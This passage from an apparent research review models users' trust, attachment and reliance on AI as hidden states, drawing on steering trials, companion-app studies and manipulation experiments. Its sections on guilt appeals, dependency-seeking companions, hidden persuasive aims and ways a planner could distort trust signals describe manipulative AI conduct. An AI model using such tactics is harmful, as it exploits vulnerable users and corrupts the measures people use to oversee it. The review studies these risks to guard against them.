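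To learn this policy, a system has to compare the long-run value of serving chocolate now with that of serving kale now. One item hardly changes satisfaction, so the two values are close together. The system also can't see satisfaction and has to estimate it. If its summary of the past puts the probabilities of the next state wrong by up to ε, its estimate of long-run value can be wrong by as much as

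ε × largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.001 allows an error of ten times the largest reward for a single step. This error comes from how the system summarises the past, so more data won't remove it. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to satisfaction in their simulation, the estimated values of chocolate and kale were almost indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction.

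Their remedy is to hold each action for several steps. Serving kale five times in a row moves satisfaction further than serving it once, so the difference in value grows and can rise above the error. They call this advantage amplification. If the better action is ahead by *A* for a single step, holding it for *k* steps increases the lead to roughly

A × (1 − γᵏ) ÷ (1 − γ).

The corrections depend on *L*, the most that the long-run value of an action can change from one step to the next. With *A* = 2, *k* = 5, γ = 0.99 and *L* = 0.001, the theorem guarantees a lead of at least 8.8. Because the planner can't switch in the middle of a run, it loses up to 2*kL* ÷ (1 − γ), or 1 unit here. When the hidden state changes more slowly, *L* is smaller and the planner loses less.

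In the simulations, holding each action for three or five steps nearly doubled the reward in the best case. The researchers also tried penalizing the planner whenever it changed its action, which still let it respond to sudden events. This helped less, and too large a penalty was worse than none.

Applied to conversation, the result suggests that a system trained message by message could easily fail to learn that cultivating trust is worthwhile, even where in theory it is. Relying on that failure would be unsafe, however, because assistants tend to keep the same manner for weeks. A developer who gives one group of users a warmer version for a month, and compares how many come back, is in effect holding one action for the whole month. The comparison could reveal a slow effect on attachment that no single message would, and the developer could select for it even if the assistant does no planning.

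### When a temporary push has a permanent effect

Even a state that fades can leave a lasting effect if it interacts with another. Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and delegation shows how. If people always delegate the same share *p* of their tasks to an AI, their skill eventually settles at

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp),

where Δ is the rate at which unused skill decays. With Δ = 2 and *p* = 0.3, everyone ends up at 0.54, whatever skill they started with. A month of heavier delegation leaves no trace in the long run.

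This changes when delegation responds to performance. As skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so people delegate more, practise less and lose more skill. When skill rises, the reverse happens and people keep improving. These two feedback loops produce the two stable outcomes described earlier.

A boundary curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. It rises with skill, so a novice can cross it with a modest amount of delegation while an expert has more room. At the point where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI, with skill θₐ, the boundary lies at a delegation level of

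(1 − θₐ) ÷ (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

With Δ = 2, this gives a threshold of one third for an AI of skill 0.5, as mentioned earlier, but only 11% for an AI of skill 0.8.

Mathematicians call this sensitivity to the starting point path dependence, but it is compatible with the Markov assumption. In this model, present skill and delegation fully determine the future, however the person reached them. Small differences grow instead of fading. A planner optimizing for reliance would only have to push someone across the boundary once, and a decay rate measured on either side would not reveal this.

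Unwarranted trust could push people into the low-skill outcome. Huang and Vishnoi find that overestimating the AI's skill makes this outcome more likely. If people believe that an AI of skill 0.5 has a skill of 0.7, the formula puts the boundary at 18% for someone of skill 0.7. For someone of skill 0.5, the boundary is at most 18%, compared with 33% if they judged the AI correctly.

A short trial could miss the harm, because someone less skilled than the AI can do better with it at first. That advantage may last until they would have caught up with the AI by practising alone, which can take much longer if the AI is better. But the model assumes that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, so practising alone was bound to give better results in the end. In a variant where people learn from the AI's output while delegating, there are still two outcomes, but skill in the worse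 one settles above zero. Nobody has yet fitted the equations to real learners.

### Averages can hide people who don't change

A single decay or learning rate also assumes that people change in roughly the same way. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 trials, they decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be correct in future.

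The researchers compared these reports with Bayes' rule, in a form equivalent to the Beta model with equal weights for successes and failures. For example, someone whose expectation of 70% accuracy carries as much weight as ten observations should lower it to 64% after one wrong answer. On average, people's reports moved about half as far as the rule required, with a slope of 0.49. That doesn't necessarily mean everyone learns at half speed, because 67.3% of the reports didn't change at all, and among those that did, the slope was 0.95, close to what Bayes' rule requires. The 0.95 slope is partly a result of selection, since it excludes every report that didn't change.

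People were more likely to change their reports when the AI's result was further from what they expected. General attitudes to automation and knowledge of AI didn't clearly predict who wouldn't update their reports on a task. People whose reports never changed over the 30 trials had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's, and their final expectations were less accurate, off by 0.30 on average compared with 0.21 for the others.

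Some people showed no updating on one task but did on another, so people can't simply be divided into those who learn and those who don't. However, someone who didn't update on one task was more likely not to update on the next. People can also report the same value when they have changed their minds slightly, because they round their answers or are bored with the slider.

Predictions of how long trust lasts depend on how stable the differences between users are. Suppose trust fades by 2% per turn on average because one user in ten loses 20% per turn and the other nine lose nothing. After 34 turns, about 90% of the group's trust will remain, whereas the average rate predicts that only half will. If every user instead had a one-in-ten chance of losing 20% on each turn, the average rate would predict the group's trust quite well.

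## What do experiments over weeks show about liking, attachment and reliance?

A transition model needs numbers for how much a given style of conversation changes liking, wanting and reliance, and over how many sessions. The most detailed measurements come from the trials Kirk and colleagues ran with 3,534 adults in the UK between April and June 2025. The trials varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with its users.

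### Setting the dose of warmth

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer pushes the model's replies towards a trait:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector.

The number λ sets the strength of the vector. Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 examples, each containing one reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. At λ = 1 the model's replies include jokes, expressions of emotion and claims to have had experiences of its own. At λ = −1 they are cold and formal, and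 at λ = 0 the vector has no effect.

The study used steering, although instructing the model to be warm would have been simpler, because users can override instructions during a conversation. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted strongly steered models by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with about 4 points for models that had only been given instructions.

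Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. In benchmark tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Some of the effects that the trials attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from the model agreeing with people more.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each participant got one of five strengths at random (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and kept it throughout. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. They rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

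### Liking and wanting move apart

The table compares people who had relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with people who had relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model is | +7.4 | Difference shrinks from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (not significant) | Difference stays about the same |
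| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Falls by 1.7 a week overall, faster at higher λ |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 | Rises by 1.9 a week overall, faster at higher λ |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

Liking for the warm versions did decline, but only slightly. Their ratings for being engaging fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap between the two.

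A single trust score can't reproduce this pattern. People who spent the month with a warm version typically found it less engaging by the end and felt less understood, but were also sadder to stop. They rated its helpfulness, the measure closest to trust, about the same as people with a cold version did. The variables also changed at different speeds. People's view of the model as a friend or a tool settled within a week, while sadness rose mainly in the fourth week.

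That late rise makes the evidence for growing attachment harder to interpret. In the final week, participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Their attachment may have deepened over the month, or it may have formed early and become visible only when the loss was near. A POMDP would represent the first explanation in its transition model and the second in its observation model. The steeper rise at higher λ doesn't distinguish between the two, because people who were already more attached would also react more strongly to the approaching end.

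As a behavioural test, Kirk and colleagues told participants after the last task that the servers would be shut down, then let them either leave or say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random. On average, goodbye rates didn't differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

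A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. Either one conversation is too little to change that interest, or the change fades within a month. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it measured interest only at the follow-up.

Reliance depended more on the topic than on the model's manner. Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they had acted on the AI's advice that week and whether they wished they could consult it between sessions. Relationship-seeking raised the combined score by 2.7 points, and emotional conversations raised it by 8.6. The difference in scores between emotional and political conversations grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A planner that can steer conversations towards personal matters may therefore influence reliance more than one that can only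 adjust its tone.

### The strongest effect is in the middle

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the model less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. The study tested only five doses, so the true peak could be well above or below 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model scored λ = 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either extreme.

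A planner would use too much warmth if its model had attachment rising linearly with warmth. It would do better to look for the level that works best, which may differ between users.

The results also bear on *c*, the immediate approval that Oberman's adviser gives up by cultivating reliance. If we treat warmth as a way of cultivating reliance and the engagement rating as approval, *c* was negative throughout the trial, because warmth raised the rating by 11 points in the first session and still raised it by 4 in the twentieth. A developer who trains on ratings of first conversations would overestimate how much people will like a warm model after a month, though the warm model would still be rated higher at that point.

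### People differ in direction as well as speed

Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in liking and wanting for each person, measuring wanting by sadness at the end of the week. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more but want it less, and 23.0% came to want it more but like it less. The researchers regard this last pattern as a sign that dependency may be forming.

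They then compared how common that pattern was in the randomly assigned groups. The number needed to harm is how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected, and it equals 1 divided by the difference in risk.

| Exposure | Number needed to harm | Odds ratio | Implied share with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI | 23 | 1.28 | About 25% against 21% |
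| Emotional instead of political topics | 23 | 1.27 | About 25% against 21% |
| Both instead of neither | 11 | 1.70 | About 27% against 18% |

The combined exposure most closely resembles using a companion app. But nearly one in five people who discussed policy with a cold model also showed the pattern, so warmth and emotional topics account for only part of it.

The 23.0% figure is less reliable than the comparisons between groups. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the AI. Each person's trend in wanting is estimated from at most four weekly answers, including one from the unusual final week. The statistical model also pulls individual trends towards the average, which was upward for wanting. These problems affect all the groups, so they are less likely to explain the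 differences between groups.

The users who wanted more of the AI got little measurable benefit from it. After a month, relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or on loneliness and social connection (0.04). People felt somewhat better straight after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank as the sessions went on. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy conversations helped a little and the emotional ones made no difference. For a planner, then, users' sadness at parting is a poor measure of how much the conversations help them.

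### Whom people turn to afterwards

A month of conversation can also change whom people want to confide in. In a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. Some discussed personal topics, some non-personal topics, and some chose freely. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) reports how many preferred to discuss personal issues with an AI before and after the trial.

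| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The groups differed a good deal at the start, so the analysis adjusts for initial preference. After adjustment, the odds of preferring an AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group and 2.25 times as high in the free-choice group as in the non-personal group.

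*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this trial to argue that people drift into emotional reliance on AI. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague and gets a sympathetic reply. They now think better of AI as a confidant and turn to it again, and each good experience makes it harder to go back to human support, which is less predictable.

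The trial supports the first half of this account better than the second. The free-choice group shows that a general-purpose assistant can shift preferences without being instructed to act as a companion. But people in the personal group discussed personal matters because the researchers told them to, rather than by accident. Two measurements a month apart also can't show that the process reinforces itself. That would require evidence that people whose preference shifted early then confided in AI more often, and that confiding more shifted their preference further.

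*Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study rather than an experiment, examined Character.AI users at two points in time. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. However, people who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to the app for that reason.

Shi and colleagues expect memory to speed up attachment, so they want regulators to limit how much an assistant remembers between emotional conversations. The steering trial gives this proposal little support. Participants noticed when the model remembered them (83.6 on a 100-point scale, against 33.0 when it didn't), but memory had almost no effect on how much they liked it and only scattered effects on the relationship. Even without memory, relationship-seeking models seemed to remember people better than other models did, which is a further reason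 to doubt that wiping an assistant's memory would change the user's side of the relationship much.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that, in the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who initially trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially drawn to it became more dependent on it. A model that starts with the same estimate of trust and attachment for every new user would miss these differences.

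### A new chatbot for people who already have a companion

Users may also bring attachments from one system to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot had a short instruction to act as a companion, but no name, character or avatar.

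People's feelings about their own companions strongly predicted how they felt about the new chatbot. In the first week, their attachment to it was 0.30 points below their attachment to their own companion on a seven-point scale, a difference that wasn't significant. The gap widened to 0.79 in the second week, then narrowed to 0.37 and 0.24. But the distress people expected to feel if they lost access was about 0.65 to 0.73 points lower for the new chatbot every week. Apparently, people can quite quickly come to relate to a new chatbot much as they do to their own companion, while still expecting to miss it less.

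The dip in the second week is hard to explain with one hidden variable. If the same rule turns each week's attachment into the next week's, and never moves a more attached user below a less attached one, then attachment that starts to fall can keep falling or level off but can't recover, leaving random variation aside. A model would need a second variable, such as novelty that wears off while familiarity builds up more slowly.

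The recovery may have more mundane explanations. The chatbot could draw on earlier conversations from the second session onwards, so it wasn't quite the same chatbot each week. Only 84 people were left by the fourth week, and if those who disliked the chatbot dropped out, the average would recover without anyone changing their mind. The study also had no comparison group.

### Feeling responsible for the companion

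So far, attachment has meant that a user seeks comfort from the system. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that companion apps also exploit people's motivation to give comfort. Psychologists distinguish an attachment system, which makes people seek protection when they are distressed, from a caregiving system, which makes them offer protection when someone else is distressed. A companion that appears lonely or hurt can trigger the caregiving system even in a user who needs nothing from the companion.

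De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to leave. One reply told the user that the companion existed only for them. In an experiment with people from the general population, such replies made participants stay longer. De Freitas describes a "double whammy" for users who are attached and also feel responsible, because leaving means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them.

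He makes two predictions that could test the idea.

- Making users more attached, for example through repeated conversations, should strengthen the effect of guilt appeals.
- Feelings of responsibility and guilt should help explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers account for attachment.

The first prediction, that attachment amplifies a guilt appeal, requires a model with a term that multiplies the two. If the model only added their effects on a user's reluctance to leave, the appeal would raise that reluctance by the same amount for everyone. The model would also need a separate variable for felt responsibility, because a guilt appeal can keep a user in the conversation while lowering both trust and liking.

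De Freitas also claims that people's relationships with AI companions show all four established signs of attachment. Users keep the companion close, grieve when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and gain confidence from it in other parts of their lives. He concedes that the evidence for the last sign is tentative. Some of the evidence for grief comes from his own research, described in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). He and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two chatbot updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% when Replika removed erotic roleplay, and from 20% to 33% when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Reddit posters are likely to be heavier users than most, and angry users have more reason to post after an unwelcome change.

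Others doubt that "attachment" is the right word. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies which concluded that people can form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction. The dispute matters for modelling because sadness at one moment could reflect either a lasting bond, which would need a slowly changing variable, or disappointment at losing a favourite feature, which might need only a temporary one.

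Interviews give a better sense of what feeling responsible is like. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people, mostly aged 18 to 25, who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a man said he was tired of studying, his companion said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to reassure it. Others said their companions ended every turn with a question, so conversations had no natural stopping point.

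Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. Their interviews show what the companions wrote and how people felt about it, but can't establish what the designers intended. In the most alarming case, a companion threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up, but another user had created that character from a novel. Interviews with sixteen people, recruited largely through online communities, also can't show how common such behaviour is, and six of the sixteen had already ended their relationship with the companion.

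### What a constant dose leaves out

A planner can change its warmth from day to day, but each participant in the steering trial had the same λ for the whole month. The trial therefore tested five fixed policies and not the effect of switching between them. A model that starts warm and then cools might keep the early appeal without the later habituation, or it might distress people who have grown used to the warmth. Researchers could find out by changing λ at random between sessions, or even between turns. Changing it between turns would also help them identify which remarks matter, which they can't do from ratings given at the end of a conversation.

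The month-long trials also provide little evidence about how quickly attachment fades, because measurement ended when the conversations did. The closest evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 625 active ChatGPT users were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Those who stopped for fourteen days became slightly less lonely than the others and spent more time with people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they had gone back to using AI.

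The result suggests that some effects of a change in use outlast the change. During the break, participants asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI, and some may have kept doing so afterwards. The result doesn't provide a decay rate for an emotional bond, because loneliness is different from attachment and 84.4% of these users turned to AI mostly for productivity.

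## Can trust and attachment be inferred from what users say and do?

Researchers could track attachment in the month-long trials because they asked participants about it every week. A deployed assistant rarely gets such answers, so it has to estimate the user's state from ordinary conversation. To build the observation model this requires, researchers need a scale for the hidden state, a list of behaviours, and records of both from the same people at the same time.

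*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* models a driver's trust in an automated car as a hidden state. It scores trust from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire from Muir's research on people who supervise automatic controllers. On each stretch of road, the car registers any incident (a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck), whether the driver takes over, and whether the car handles it. An online study with 100 people supplied the probabilities that link trust to takeovers. Then 21 people drove in a simulator and recorded their trust with buttons on the steering wheel, which gave the researchers a direct report of the state the car had to estimate. However, the paper's belief formula averages over everything the driver might have done instead of using what the driver did, so, taken literally, it estimates trust from the transition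 model alone.

Trust is harder to infer from behavior with a chatbot than with an automated car. The car can detect when a driver takes over, but a user who decides to ignore a chatbot's advice usually does so after closing the app, when the chatbot can't observe it.

### One behaviour, several explanations

Suppose an assistant tells a user which of two tax forms to send, and she reports that she has sent it. She may trust the assistant, but she may also be in a hurry or have nobody else to ask. The numbers in the table are invented.

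| The user | Belief at the start | Chance she follows the advice | Belief after she follows it once | Belief after she follows it many times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the assistant | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Doubts it but is in a hurry | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Doubts it but has nobody else to ask | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Doubts it and has other options | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

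Her following the advice is evidence against only the last explanation. The other three predict the same behaviour, so the planner's belief that she trusts the assistant can never pass 0.50, however often she complies. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data of the same kind can't separate the three explanations, and the final split between them depends entirely on the planner's initial belief.

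A different kind of observation can help, such as whether she opens a link the assistant offers to the tax office's own guidance. Suppose the chance that she opens it is 0.2 if she trusts the assistant, 0.1 if she is in a hurry, 0.8 if she has nobody else to ask and 0.9 if she has other options. If she follows the advice once and opens the link, the planner's belief that she trusts the assistant falls to 0.27. If she follows the advice but doesn't open the link, that belief rises to 0.59, but there is still a 0.33 chance that she was just in a hurry. To distinguish trust from hurry, the planner would have to see what she does on a day when she has time. The table-clearing robot used the same approach when it reached for the fish can to test a person's trust.

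A planner rewarded only for getting this one form sent does not need to model the user's reasons. It does need to model them to predict what she will do next week, when she is no longer in a hurry, or to choose between reassuring her and showing her the evidence. Anyone assessing whether her trust is warranted must also first establish that she trusts the assistant.

### What each signal measures

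The signals a system could use differ in what they measure and in how easily the system can distort them.

| Signal | What it measures most directly | What else affects it | How a system could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The attitude a user reports | Politeness, mood, rounding | Ask just after a success or a compliment |
| Compliance | Reliance | Hurry, the effort of checking, lack of alternatives | Recommend what the user was about to do anyway |
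| Disclosure | Willingness to confide | The topic, how badly the user needs help | Ask personal questions or offer invented confidences |
| Return visits | Frequency of use, and perhaps wanting | Work, boredom, notifications | Leave something unfinished or make leaving feel unkind |
| Wording | How the user addresses the system | Manners, writing style, role-play | Set a tone that the user copies |

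Questionnaires come closest to measuring trust as an attitude, and they can measure its parts separately. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked people whether AI assistants generally give competent advice, have users' best interests in mind and are honest about their aims. These questions draw on a theory of trust within organisations that distinguishes ability, benevolence and integrity. A fourth question, whether people would act on an assistant's advice without double-checking it, is closer to a measure of reliance. After a conversation, participants also rated how reliable, capable, sincere and ethical the particular assistant was. Averaging such ratings into a single score would give a middling result for someone who thinks an assistant is very capable but quite dishonest.

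But people won't fill in a questionnaire after every message, and their answers can be sluggish, as Biswas and colleagues found.

A planner rewarded for a signal also has an incentive to learn the distortions in the last column. Combining signals protects against this only if no single tactic shifts them all. A warmer tone might raise ratings, disclosure and return visits, and the planner would then appear to have three separate pieces of evidence for trust when it had only measured the effect of its own tone.

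### Reading the change from a transcript

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can infer a change of mind from a whole conversation. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK each discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations the assistant had a harmful hidden aim, such as making a lonely user more dependent on AI. In others it had a benign hidden aim or none. Before and after the conversation, each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that AI can provide emotional support. The researchers call the dataset and its classification of manipulative tactics PUPPET.

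Four language models then predicted each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. In the table, a negative bias means the predicted change was too low on average.

| Model | Correlation with the real change | Typical error in points | Average bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
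| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how far people's beliefs moved. The errors are also large. Guessing the average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the real changes. Some of the correlation may come from the first rating, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to rise. Adding people's demographics and personality scores changed the correlation by less than 0.01 for three of the models, and raised it from 0.38 to 0.42 for DeepSeek. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict these changes better.

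Spotting manipulative tactics was even less informative. Shen and colleagues scored the same conversations with prompts from earlier research on detecting deception, manipulation and unethical persuasion. Almost all the scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The highest correlation, 0.14, was for a general rating of how persuasive the assistant was. This fits the hidden-state model, because a tactic is part of the system's action, and the same action changes some people's beliefs a lot and others' not at all.

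PUPPET measures beliefs about a topic rather than trust in the assistant, which may be easier or harder to infer. The models were also given finished conversations, whereas a planner has to estimate the effect of a remark before making it.

### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for emotional overreliance in conversations that people had held for their own reasons. Emotional overreliance is reliance on an AI for emotional support that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. The researchers drew 14 indicators from published research, and annotators applied them to 114 transcripts from 110 users of Character.AI and Replika. The users had donated their chats after a survey, apparently the one by Hwang and colleagues described earlier. The researchers left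 out 41 transcripts that contained only role-play.

At least one indicator appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of the users' 12,726 turns. The most widespread indicator was treating the AI as a genuine companion (58 transcripts), followed by talking at length about one's private life (35) and trusting the AI's personal advice (22). Five transcripts accounted for 61% of the turns with an indicator. These figures cover only people who volunteered their chats, and many of the indicators are harmless on their own. The annotators found harm connected with the AI relationship in 12 transcripts.

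The researchers then asked three open language models to find each indicator. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. For 12 of the 14 indicators, at least one combination of model and prompt reached their main target of 0.70. The best detector of emotional deference, where users let the AI judge their feelings or relationships for them, scored 0.93.

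These scores overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers picked the best combination using the same conversations they scored it on, and they tested each detector on sets with one true case for every four false ones. In the full collection, emotional deference occurs in only 87 of the 12,726 turns. Suppose a detector finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. On the test sets, 88% of its flags would be right and its F1 would be 0.89. On the full collection, it would flag about 78 true cases and 379 false ones, so only 17% of its flags would be right. The real drop may be smaller, because half the false cases in the test sets contained other indicators, which made them easy to confuse with true ones.

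No detector found the turns in which users no longer felt a need to talk to other people, or the one case of compulsive return, but there were very few examples of either. Compulsive return also shows in when and how often someone opens the app, so the wording of a single turn is a poor way to detect it. This limitation matters because compulsive return is the indicator closest to wanting and attachment.

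Nguyen and colleagues accept that they can't infer a user's psychological state from text, so even a detector that matched the annotators perfectly would only detect behaviour. One of their examples of dependency is a user who thanks the AI for a conversation that made her feel better, but this could equally be politeness. The donors had also answered questions about attachment in the original survey, so comparing those answers with the marked turns would help test the indicators.

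### Using a state without naming it

An assistant can treat attached users differently without having a variable for attachment. A belief state is calculated from the conversation so far, so a policy that chooses replies directly from the conversation can, in principle, do everything a belief-based policy can. Training only has to link patterns of words to the replies that get more reward when they follow those patterns.

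Suppose 30% of users are attached to an assistant. An affectionate reply gains 2 units of reward with an attached user, perhaps because they stay longer, and loses 1 unit with anyone else. If the system can't tell users apart, affection brings

0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1

on average, so training favours plain replies. But suppose that 40% of attached users, and 10% of the others, at some point write something like "you're the only one who listens". Of the people who write this, 63% are attached, and affection towards them brings about 0.9 on average. Towards everyone else it brings −0.33.

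A system that learns by trial and error can compare the average reward of affectionate replies in conversations with and without a phrase that attached users tend to use. If the reward is higher with the phrase, the system will end up being affectionate mainly to attached people, although it never stores an estimate of anyone's attachment. Leaving trust and attachment out of the design would not prevent this, nor would auditing the design for them. A later section describes language models that learned to single out vulnerable simulated users.

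It is less clear whether ordinary assistants use what they know about a person this well. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats conversation as noisy evidence of a hidden user state, though the states it covers are matters such as health, location and routine, not trust. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, without saying that they have moved. The researchers asked models directly whether the old fact still held, and also made requests that a model could answer well only if it had taken the change into account.

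In cases like this one, the open model Qwen3.5-27B recognised the outdated fact 76% of the time when asked, but adapted its help only 39% of the time. LiCoMemory, a system that adds a separate memory to a language model, instead adapted its help more often (22.5%) than it recognised the change (15.5%). Acting on a user's state and reporting it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, so asking a model what it knows about a user may not reveal everything that affects its replies. The best off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of all the tests, but none of these models had been trained to take advantage of the user's state, so the results don't show how well they could learn to do so.

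### Do weak signals protect people?

One objection is that if systems read people this badly, they should also be bad at exploiting them. The attachment example supports this up to a point. In that example, affectionate replies are the better choice only when the chance that a user is attached is above one third. If 35% of unattached users wrote the telltale phrase instead of 10%, seeing it would raise that chance from 0.30 to only 0.329, and plain replies would remain the better choice for every user. Chao and colleagues' results also support the objection, since models often had the relevant sentence in their input but gave help that ignored it.

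However, weak signals protect users only from influence that depends on telling one user from another. In the steering trial, the warmer versions increased attachment without inferring anything about the participants. In the example, the system would be affectionate to everyone if affection had a positive average return.

Weak signals can also add up over a long relationship. Ten independent signals, each as weak as the phrase in the less revealing case, would raise the estimated probability of attachment from 0.30 to 0.62. Ten repetitions of one habitual phrase would reveal much less. Signals that are equally likely whether or not someone is attached don't change the estimate, however many there are, as with the user who keeps sending the right tax form.

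A company can make many wrong guesses across millions of users and still profit on average, but a safeguard has to make a decision about one person. If a warning system guesses wrong, it may, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, disrupt a relationship that the user finds supportive. Signals too poor for a reliable warning may therefore still be good enough for a training process that only has to raise the average reward. Poor observability does make targeting harder, especially early in a relationship, but it doesn't limit how much a system can influence people in general.

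### What users can see

Users also have to infer what the system is trying to achieve, because they can't observe it. Smith and colleagues tested the effect of telling them. They had 488 people in the US ask for advice from an assistant that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. For instance, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Each person sent seven to ten messages.

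About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM. After the assistant's third reply, DISARM showed a warning that the assistant could be manipulative. A tag under each manipulative reply then identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. These participants could click to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible hidden aim. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

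| Average result | Ordinary window | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change towards the assistant's aim (0–100 scale) | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Increase in confidence in that belief rating | 11.15 | 10.73 |
| Trust that the assistant had good intentions (out of 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of the advice as biased (out of 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

Without the labels, people generally thought the assistant meant well while it was moving their beliefs towards its hidden aim. The labels reduced the belief change by 78%. They lowered ratings of the assistant's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered ratings of its capability and people's intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. This difference is another reason to model trust and reliance separately. A planner that tracked only changes in reliance would underestimate how much it had damaged people's view of its motives.

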